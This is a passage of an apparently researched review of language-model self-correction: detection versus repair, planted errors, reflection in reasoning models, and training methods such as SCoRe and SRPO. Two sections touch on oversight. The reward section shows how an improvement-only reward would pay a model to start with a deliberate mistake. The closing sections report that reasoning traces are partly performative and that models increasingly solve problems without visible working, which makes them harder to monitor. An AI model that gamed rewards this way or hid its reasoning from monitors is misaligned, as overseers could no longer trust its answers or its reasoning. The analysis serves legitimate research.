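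Differences between the prompts could also explain the link with reasoning. On these tasks, the first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" or told it to answer with one letter, while the revision prompt let it think step by step. Tasks that need the most reasoning would then gain most from the second prompt, even if the critique were useless. This is the weak-first-prompt problem that Huang and Kamoi described. It does not affect the exam, where the first prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, but on the satisfiability puzzles only the second prompt told the model to check each condition in turn.

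The study also has no baseline that uses the same amount of computation for a fresh attempt. For the puzzles, we can estimate what a fresh attempt might achieve. If a model with initial accuracy a recognised and discarded every wrong solution, then tried once more with the same chance of success, its final accuracy would be 1 − (1 − a)².

| Model | Predicted by a perfect check and one new attempt | Observed after revision |
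|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 99.9% | 100% |

For four of the five models, a good check followed by an ordinary second attempt would explain the result, without any special skill at repair. The estimate overstates how often a fresh attempt would succeed, because it treats all the puzzles as equally hard, and a model is less likely to solve a puzzle it has already failed. Mistral Large did clearly better than predicted, perhaps because it could fix part of a nearly correct solution or because the second prompt led it to work more carefully.

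Either way, the models must have recognised most of their correct solutions, or they would have spoiled more of them. This is evidence of self-checking on a task with explicit rules. Stav and colleagues took only one first answer per puzzle, so it is less clear that the repaired errors were systematic. At a higher temperature, the same models might have solved many of these puzzles on another try, and a short program could have checked each attempt with very little computation.

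## Experiments that separate noticing an error from repairing it

To correct a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong and then produce something better. A before-and-after score combines the two steps. If a model repairs only the errors it notices, its recovery rate is

r = d × c

where d is the share of wrong answers it recognises as wrong, and c is the share of those that it repairs. A recovery rate of 20% could come from noticing 25% of the errors and repairing 80% of those, or from noticing 80% and repairing 25%. A perfect error detector would raise the rate to 80% if the model is good at repair, but only to 25% if it is not.

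Researchers separate noticing an error from repairing it by doing one of those steps for the model. They tell the model that its answer is wrong, or where the mistake is, so that it only has to make the repair. They also plant a known error in the model's working and test whether it recovers, or keep the error fixed and change who appears to have written it.

### Repair when the location is known

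In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Most of the labels came from people without special expertise, who agreed with each other almost perfectly. Language models asked to find the same mistakes did much worse. The best, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of the solutions.

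GPT-4 reached that score when it judged each step separately. Checking steps one by one finds more mistakes but also raises more false alarms, because each check is another chance to flag an error. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a model would flag about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

To test repair alone, Tyen and colleagues used the human labels to find the first mistake in PaLM 2's solution. They cut off the solution just before that mistake, had the model rewrite that step at temperature 1, and let it finish at temperature 0. For comparison, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many originally wrong answers became right.

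| Task | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but more than half the errors remained on every task. Restarting from a random point gave 29% to 59% as much improvement, partly because a restart from anywhere before the mistake also removes it. *LLMs can correct* is therefore a generous summary. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* adds that the result is unsurprising, since continuing from a correct beginning requires only the ability to write a solution.

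The rewritten step was often identical to the faulty one, even at temperature 1, so the program redrew it until it differed, up to eight times. This is relevant to systematic error because excluding the model's most likely step gives the second most likely a chance that an ordinary redraw does not.

These location scores are out of date, at least for the strongest models. In 2026 a researcher who needed an automatic judge tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 mathematics solutions. It found the exact faulty step in 85 of the 100 incorrect solutions and accepted 97 of the 100 correct ones. It had a reference solution to compare with, which a model checking its own work lacks, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had reported that models struggled even when given a reference solution.

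The format of a solution also affects how often models correct it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* told eight open models which of their answers were wrong, but not where the mistakes were. The models corrected 34% more of these answers when they had written the solution as separate, self-contained steps than when the same text ran together.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

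Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reached conclusions that look like the opposite of Tyen's. Li had three models each answer 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, then tested detection and repair on the 346 wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
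| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

A hint that gave the location of the error hurt two of the three models, although Li reports that it hurt all three. The third model, DeepSeek, corrected three more answers with the hint than without it, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

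Li's hints were also the model's own guesses, whereas Tyen's came from human labels. The two studies therefore agree better than they seem to, since a true location helps, while a model's guess can lead it to rework a correct step. It may matter as much that Tyen's program deleted the faulty step, whereas Li left the whole wrong solution in the prompt. Pointing out an error seems to help much less than removing it. When *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) marked the true errors inside wrong solutions and gave the solutions back to GPT-4o-mini, the correction rate was about 20%, compared with 16.9% without any marks.

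Claude 3 Haiku's results don't fit the formula r = d × c. It recognised 15 errors but corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 answers that it had accepted when asked for a verdict, presumably by solving the problems again. The detection rates are also hard to interpret, because Li asked for verdicts only on wrong answers. GPT-3.5 may be good at spotting errors or may reject most answers, and we can't tell which without its false-alarm rate on right answers.

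To explain the correction rates, Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic slips that they can fix on a second look. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 346 errors suggests, because only 30 came from the strong model, DeepSeek. Three more corrections would have closed the gap between DeepSeek and the other two models, and a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if their true correction rates were the same.

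The evidence on types of error is weaker still. Each model classified its own mistakes, and no human checked the results. DeepSeek's published shares are 44%, 33% and 22%, which are impossible for 30 errors but would fit four, three and two errors out of nine. Mistakes in the answer key could also create the pattern. A handful among the 500 problems would account for a large part of DeepSeek's 30 errors but a small part of GPT-3.5's 168, and a model can't correct a right answer that was marked wrong.

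Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found the reverse ordering. They gave five models mathematical questions with four options and told them only that an answer was incorrect. A model that dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
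| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |

Here the strongest model repaired the most errors. But only two models beat guessing, and two did far worse than guessing, either because they kept the rejected answer or because they switched to another tempting wrong one. Repairing errors is therefore a separate bottleneck from noticing them. When these models revised without feedback, they also changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. Human annotators following the same procedure improved from 83% to 88% on average, so it was possible to do better on these questions by revising.

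### Errors planted in the middle of an answer

All these tests begin with a finished answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recover from an error while still writing. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, such as a decimal point, an operator or a key phrase. The first model continued from the altered text as though it had written it, with no prompt to check anything. These are the scores on GSM8K.

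| Model | Undisturbed | After the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Silver and colleagues conclude that models correct themselves more often than the literature suggests. This seems fair for the two 70B-class models without reasoning training, which recovered without prompting on more than 40% of the problems. The three smallest models mostly carried the error through to the end.

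It is unclear how far this applies to real mistakes. In one example, the problem sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the alteration changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 worked out the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and redid the calculation. The planted error contradicted a number stated in the problem, which the model would have copied correctly if left alone, whereas a model makes its own errors with the problem already in front of it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may make recovery artificially easy.

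A right final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed its error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes continuations that fix a planted error from those that silently bypass it and still reach the right answer. Counting only the fixes, models corrected themselves in 27% of continuations. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), training on planted errors did not transfer well to real ones. Even when a model caught its own error, it often made the same mistake again.

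### The same error under another name

Planted errors are better suited to comparisons, because the researcher can hold the error fixed and vary something else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Tsui defines the blind spot as

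blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. This does not mean that the model misses 65% of its errors. The average blind spot was 64.5% for fourteen open models without reasoning training, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

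The models could fix these errors in the user's message, so they did not lack the knowledge. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would leave a blind spot of roughly 7%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment could not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

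Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical response in five common sets of example conversations contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction, while the typical response in two large sets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 responses of the second kind cut its blind spot by 76%. The test was largely mathematical, but over 98% of these responses had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new knowledge.

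Evidence also suggests that the conversational role matters. Tsui measured how two small models' internal activations differed when the error was the user's and when it was the model's. Shifting the activations towards the "user" state made the models correct more of the errors planted in their own output, while random shifts of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

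Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own reply changes its position as well as its role label. The model starts a fresh reply in the first case, but in the second it continues a text that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of position. The blind spot may partly reflect a tendency not to reopen a finished answer, whoever wrote it.

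Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar comparison on agents, systems in which a model works through a task over several messages. They left a wrong claim in the agent's private reasoning and, in some conditions, added an exact copy labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. With the best label, the model explicitly rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings. Llama-3.3-70B's rejection rate on mathematics rose from 0% to 87%.

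The models reported more errors, which is useful to a person reading the log, but their final answers did not get more accurate because they had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The condition without a label also had no second copy of the claim, so part of the effect comes from setting the claim apart. In a follow-up with Qwen2.5-72B, putting the copy in plain brackets or tags accounted for some of the increase, and the role label added more.

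The blind-spot formula does not work for errors that models make unaided, because the model left all of these uncorrected in its own reply and its accuracy on them is therefore 0% by definition. Tsui instead presented these errors to the same models as if the user had made them, and the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8%. At least that share were errors that a model had the knowledge to fix but missed in its own work. The models may be unable to fix some of the rest at all. Others may be systematic, meaning that the model accepts the wrong answer regardless of who gives it.

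### Doubt at the point of failure

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) also studied natural errors. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 (in the test described above) then located the first mistake in 2,017 faulty solutions. These solutions all came from problems that the model that wrote them solved on some attempts and failed on others.

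At the first mistake, the models' average stated confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, confidence ranked correct steps above incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence therefore gives little evidence that the models detected their errors.

Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. In a further condition, Theron also prompted the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence fell below 50%. The last column of the table, calculated from Theron's counts, shows how often ordinary attempts at these problems succeeded.

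| Model | Corrected, tag says 95% | Tag says 10% | 10%, told to re-examine | Ordinary attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 60% |

The low number contains no information about what went wrong, yet it raised every model's correction rate. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detection, not repair. The claim about detection is well supported, but the claim about repair is harder to accept because no model repaired even 40% of its errors, on problems it was able to solve. Telling the models directly that the step contained an error did little better, with a best result of 43%.

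Starting again from scratch would probably work better than repairing a faulty solution. Comparing repairs with ordinary attempts is a little unfair, since faulty solutions come more often from harder problems, but the differences are large. Once a wrong step is in the text, it seems to make the model more likely to continue to the same wrong answer, so deleting the step may help more than questioning it.

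Casting doubt on correct steps also does harm. When Theron put the 10% tag on correct steps and told Llama to re-examine low-confidence work, Llama went back over its reasoning in 92% of cases, and its success rate was 22.8 points lower than with the 95% tag. On faulty steps, the same change raised the success rate by 15.9 points. If an automatic monitor flagged steps in Llama's reasoning as doubtful, at least 22.8/(22.8 + 15.9), or 59%, of the flagged steps would therefore need to be faulty to avoid lowering the success rate overall. For Mistral, the figure is 81%.

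### A reviewer's threshold can move

A detector's false alarms depend partly on how readily it objects, which can change unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested how a model reviews a solution after it has reviewed and repaired another one in the same conversation. The model made the earlier repair itself but had not written the solution it repaired, so the effect should not be described as leniency toward others after fixing one's own mistakes.

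Researchers gave three open models 465 mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. The request was the same whether the earlier exchange was a review and repair of a different solution or an unrelated task of the same length. Each model reviewed every solution eight times with each of five wordings of the instructions.

Compared with the unrelated task, the earlier review and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points (a relative reduction of 9% to 25%). Labelling the earlier work as another model's made almost no difference on two of the three models, which is evidence against the explanation that models favour their own work.

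Fewer false alarms could mean better judgement or only more reluctance to object. To distinguish them, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also measured detection on 929 faulty solutions and used two standard quantities:

sensitivity d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, and this c is unrelated to the repair share above. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, and a higher threshold means the reviewer objects less readily. With Ministral-3-14B, detection fell from 96.9% with no earlier exchange to 95.7% with one, and false alarms fell from 69.1% to 62.6%. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while the threshold rose from −1.18 to −1.02. The threshold shift was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations and the change in sensitivity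 in none, although the test for sensitivity was only half as precise.

The leniency helped because these models had been flagging errors far too often. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were plainly wrong. The same shift would make a reviewer that already misses many errors miss even more. The shift may not occur in every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models in advance because changing the instructions did not affect their false-alarm rates, and in one of them the earlier repair slightly increased false alarms.

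## Reflection inside reasoning models and the effect of training for it

A reasoning model can review its work without a second prompt. While solving a problem, it may write "Wait, the school returned two boxes, not two pencils", go back a few steps and continue from there. Researchers call this reflection. Because reflection comes from training and happens before the user sees an answer, tests of prompted self-critique do not settle whether reflection corrects errors.

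### How training produces reflection

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made this style of reasoning common. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer, such as a comparison with an answer key.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and gives each one a score called its advantage:

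advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose three of eight responses are correct, and a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Training raises the probability of tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. If responses that stop to recheck a step are correct more often, words like "Wait" become more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on them directly.

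This process can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally, because a response that never appears in a group cannot be rewarded. Developers therefore often train the model on written examples of reflection first. Many smaller models learn to reflect by imitating the traces of larger models, meaning the reasoning those models write before their answers.

A developer can also reward reflection itself. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions about images. Each response contained a first solution, a reflection and a second solution, and earned rewards for the reflection as well as for format and length.

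| First solution | Second solution | Reward for first solution | Reward for reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for reflection is twice as large for repairing an answer as for preserving one. With this reward alone, a model would earn more by starting with a mistake and then fixing it, but the reward for the first solution more than offsets that gain.

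The smaller of the two models averaged 53.5% on five tests, compared with 49.8% after ordinary GRPO. Part of the gain came from training on about 10,000 examples before reinforcement learning, in which a larger OpenAI model with access to the right answers wrote the reflections. Without those examples, the average was 51.2%. Wan and colleagues do not report accuracy before and after the reflection, so the model may simply have learned to write better first solutions.

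### SCoRe and the two ways of failing to learn correction

Google DeepMind had already tried to train self-correction in 2024 with a method called SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. It targets intrinsic self-correction, and the model revises its answer once after a general instruction to look for errors.

Kumar and colleagues found that collecting successful corrections and training a model to imitate them fails to teach it to correct itself, for two reasons. The first, distribution mismatch, is that the examples contain the mistakes the model made before training, while the trained model makes different ones. The second, behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then hardly change it, which is an easier way to get the second answer right than learning to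 correct mistakes.

SCoRe trains in two stages. Stage one rewards only the second answer and uses a penalty to keep the first answers close to the original model's, so the model has to improve by revising. Stage two rewards both answers, and the second gets a bonus if it improves on the first and a penalty if it is worse. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems.

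| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, which gives the published gain of 15.6 points. Nearly all of that gain, 14.4 points, came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of right answers that revision made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 15%.

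After training, the model's revisions repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, a difference too large to come from merely redrawing the answers (McNemar's statistic is 13.4). Revision added 4.4 points, less than the 7.4 points added by better first answers.

### What happens after the first answer in a trace

SCoRe makes the model commit to a first answer, which a researcher can score. In a reasoning trace, the first answer is not marked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, therefore had another language model read each trace line by line and mark every line that stated a possible final answer or left only a trivial step to reach one. This second model only had to understand what the question asked for, not solve the problem. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94% of them. A program then compared each marked answer with the answer key.

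In a trace for the pencil problem, the model might get 166, recheck the boxes and get 144, then try another method and get 144 again. This trace contains three candidate answers and two reflections, the first of which corrects the answer and the second confirms it.

Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 responses from each model on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong candidate into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

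The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because most reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. Another of their experiments better shows the effect on errors. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer, and compared its accuracy at that point with its accuracy after the full trace. The last column is calculated from their figures.

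| Test | Stopped at first candidate | Full trace | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

On average, continuing past the first candidate answer removed about a fifth of the errors, net of any new ones. Some of that reduction may be an artifact of the detector, if it stopped the model at a line that was not really an answer. The reduction is still worthwhile, and it is easy to miss when the headline figure is 2%.

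Kang and colleagues also count any checking before the first candidate answer as ordinary reasoning, so their method ignores it. On hard problems, the first candidate appears later in the trace, and a model may backtrack several times before reaching it. Their evidence is that models seldom overturn an answer once they have written it down, which is a narrower claim than that reflection does little.

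### More corrections in the training data

Training on traces full of reflection makes models better, apparently by improving their first answers rather than by teaching them to correct answers. Kang and colleagues cut a set of traces after each of the first six candidate answers and trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens. Models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on one. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3.

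They found the same split when they compared two other models before and after reinforcement learning. First candidate answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

They then tried to teach correction directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had two traces from Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong candidate and one whose candidates were all correct. They built five training sets, each using the correcting trace for a different share of the problems. The table shows how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a correct one.

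| Share of problems with a correcting trace | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Neither column has an upward trend, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Kang and colleagues did not test why. Distribution mismatch is a likely reason, since the traces corrected Qwen3-8B's mistakes and the two small models make their own mistakes. Imitating a correcting trace also has the side effect of teaching a model to write the wrong candidate as well as the correction.

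### A claim that effective reflection can be taught

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, are more optimistic. They had a model critique its own solutions, kept only the critiques that led to the correct answer, and trained the model to write critiques like these. Most of their tests used about two critiques that corrected a wrong solution for every one that confirmed a right one. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and used a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, to score the quality of the reflection from 0 to 10.

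The score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the critique training, and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Training the model on the same amount of its own correct answers raised the score only to 59.1%. Critiques therefore seem to be better training material than plain solutions, but it is less clear that the model learned to correct itself.

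Wang and colleagues measure this with an "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection words, such as "Wait", that occur in correct responses. If correct responses contained, on average, as many of these words as incorrect ones, the ratio would equal the accuracy. It therefore tends to rise whenever accuracy rises, whatever the cause.

On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.1% and the ratio from 0.26 to 0.50. Higher accuracy alone would have raised the ratio to about 0.32. The rest of the increase came from wrong responses containing 1.7 times as many reflection words as right ones, down from 3.6 times. This change could mean that the model corrected its errors better, but it could equally mean that it wrote shorter responses when it was failing.

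They also tested the model as a reviewer of 30 AIME answers by a different model, 7 of which were right.

| Reviewer | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Reviewer's own accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 1 | 2 | 55.6% |
| After critique training | 10 | 4 | 1 | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15 | 9 | 1 | 63.1% |

The reviewer corrected nine wrong answers and spoiled one right answer, which is unlikely to be chance. But it scored higher without the drafts, solving 63.1% of the problems alone and 50% after reading the other model's answers. The nine corrections may therefore be on problems it could already solve, and they are weak evidence about how well it corrects its own mistakes.

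These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues' training may have raised accuracy mainly by improving first answers. A model has to work through a problem to critique a solution to it, and Wang and colleagues do not separate first candidates from later ones.

### What a reward for the final answer does to the first one

Reinforcement learning may even give a model less reason to get its first answer right. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, derive this from the formula for accuracy after one revision, a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r, where r is the recovery rate and h the harm rate. A right first answer ends up right with probability 1 − h, and a wrong one with probability r. When only the final answer earns a reward, the advantage of being right the first time is the difference between the two:

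value of a right first answer = 1 − r − h

With r = 0.30 and h = 0.05, a right first answer adds 0.65 of a full reward. If the model gets better at repair and r rises to 0.60, it adds only 0.35. Good correction makes a good first answer less necessary, so training does less to encourage one.

A reward for improvement, meaning the final score minus the first, is worse. A right first answer can then only lose reward, by h on average, while a wrong one gains r on average. Starting with a right answer instead of a wrong one therefore changes the expected reward by −(r + h), or −0.35 in the example, so the model gets more reward by starting with a mistake. SCoRe's bonus has this form, so it matters that SCoRe also rewards the first answer. Under SRPO's rewards, a right first solution raises the expected reward by 0.75 − 0.5(r + h), or 0.575 with the same rates.

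Lin and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about videos. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model receives a coarse preview of the video and a few sharper frames. It gives an answer, then either keeps it, looks at the same frames again or fetches new ones. All the versions in the table started from the same supervised model.

| Training | Video-MME, first | Final | MLVU, first | Final | LongVideoBench, first | Final |
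|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 60.4 | 60.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Reward for the outcome | 60.3 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| Protected first answer | 64.2 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 62.3 | 65.2 |

The outcome reward improved the final answers on all three tests and barely changed the first answers. Lin and colleagues call this "confidence erosion", but the largest fall in first-answer accuracy was only 0.4 points. The formula does not predict a fall either, since 0.65 of a reward is still an incentive to get the first answer right. The outcome reward in this experiment also included a bonus for every repaired answer, which further lowers the value of a right first answer, so the middle row is not a pure test of the derivation.

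The version in the last row rewards the first answer for being correct. It separately scores the review, giving 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and −0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another. It also adds several safeguards, including extra weight on the first answer whenever its accuracy falls too low. Together, these changes raised final accuracy by an average of 3.7 points compared with the outcome reward. When Lin and colleagues introduced only the separate reward for the first answer, which is the change that follows most directly from the formula, first-answer accuracy on Video-MME rose by just 0.7 points. They ran each version once, so a difference that small could be noise.

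The result also shows that judging a model by how much its revisions help can be misleading. On Video-MME, revision added 0.5 points after training with the outcome reward and 0.3 points after training with the protected first answer, but the second model's final accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

The formula suggests how this result can be consistent with that of Kang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning improved first answers and barely changed reflection. In an ordinary mathematics trace, a model rarely changes its answer, so r and h are small and most of any gain in first-answer accuracy carries through to the final answer. In the video task, the model can fetch evidence it has not seen, which makes repair much easier. It repaired about 26% of its wrong answers when it fetched new frames, compared with 6.2% when it only looked again at the old ones. The gap is wide, although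 the two rates are not strictly comparable because the model chose which questions to treat in each way.

### Whether the written reflection does the work

All these studies count what a model writes. A model might settle on an answer internally and then write a check that doesn't affect it, or it might correct a mistake without writing about it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters settle on an answer, using seven reasoning tests. After each step of a trace, they applied the logit lens, which passes the model's internal activations through its own output layer to show what it is already likely to write. They counted the model as committed once the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on only 61.9%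 of steps.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into types. In 58% of the recorded disagreements, the trace continued while the internal signal barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps with other text had almost no effect on the accuracy of the final answers, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Part of that difference may be due to position, because steps written after the model has settled on an answer probably come later, when the trace already contains more of the useful reasoning.

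This is fairly good evidence that some visible deliberation has no effect on the model's answer. It is much less informative about self-correction, because the measurement tracks the probability of the correct answer. It cannot show when a model settles on a wrong answer, which is the error reflection would have to correct.

A trace with idle steps can also still be useful. Written reasoning tended to raise accuracy most in the settings where the text and the internal signal agreed least, although much of that pattern comes from one planning test. On that test, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 98.3% of the time, while the text and signal agreed on a third of the steps.

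The strongest models may depend even less on what they write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One change is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The estimated limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

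A model that can do that much work without writing it out can presumably check some answers that way too. A count of the corrections in its trace would then miss some, and a trace with no corrections would be weak evidence that the model made none.

### Thinking that users cannot switch off

Running the same model with and without reflection is the cleanest way to measure what reflection adds. Althoubi did this with two open Qwen3 models and found that reasoning reduced the number of wrong answers but made the remaining ones coincide more often. Outside researchers can no longer run this experiment on some leading commercial models.

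Claude Opus 5 lets users turn thinking off, except at the highest effort levels. Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request tries to do so, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* also lists thinking as always on for Claude Fable 5.2, but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5 omits the text of its thinking by default and may refuse requests to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, which also makes it harder to count candidate answers as Kang and colleagues did.

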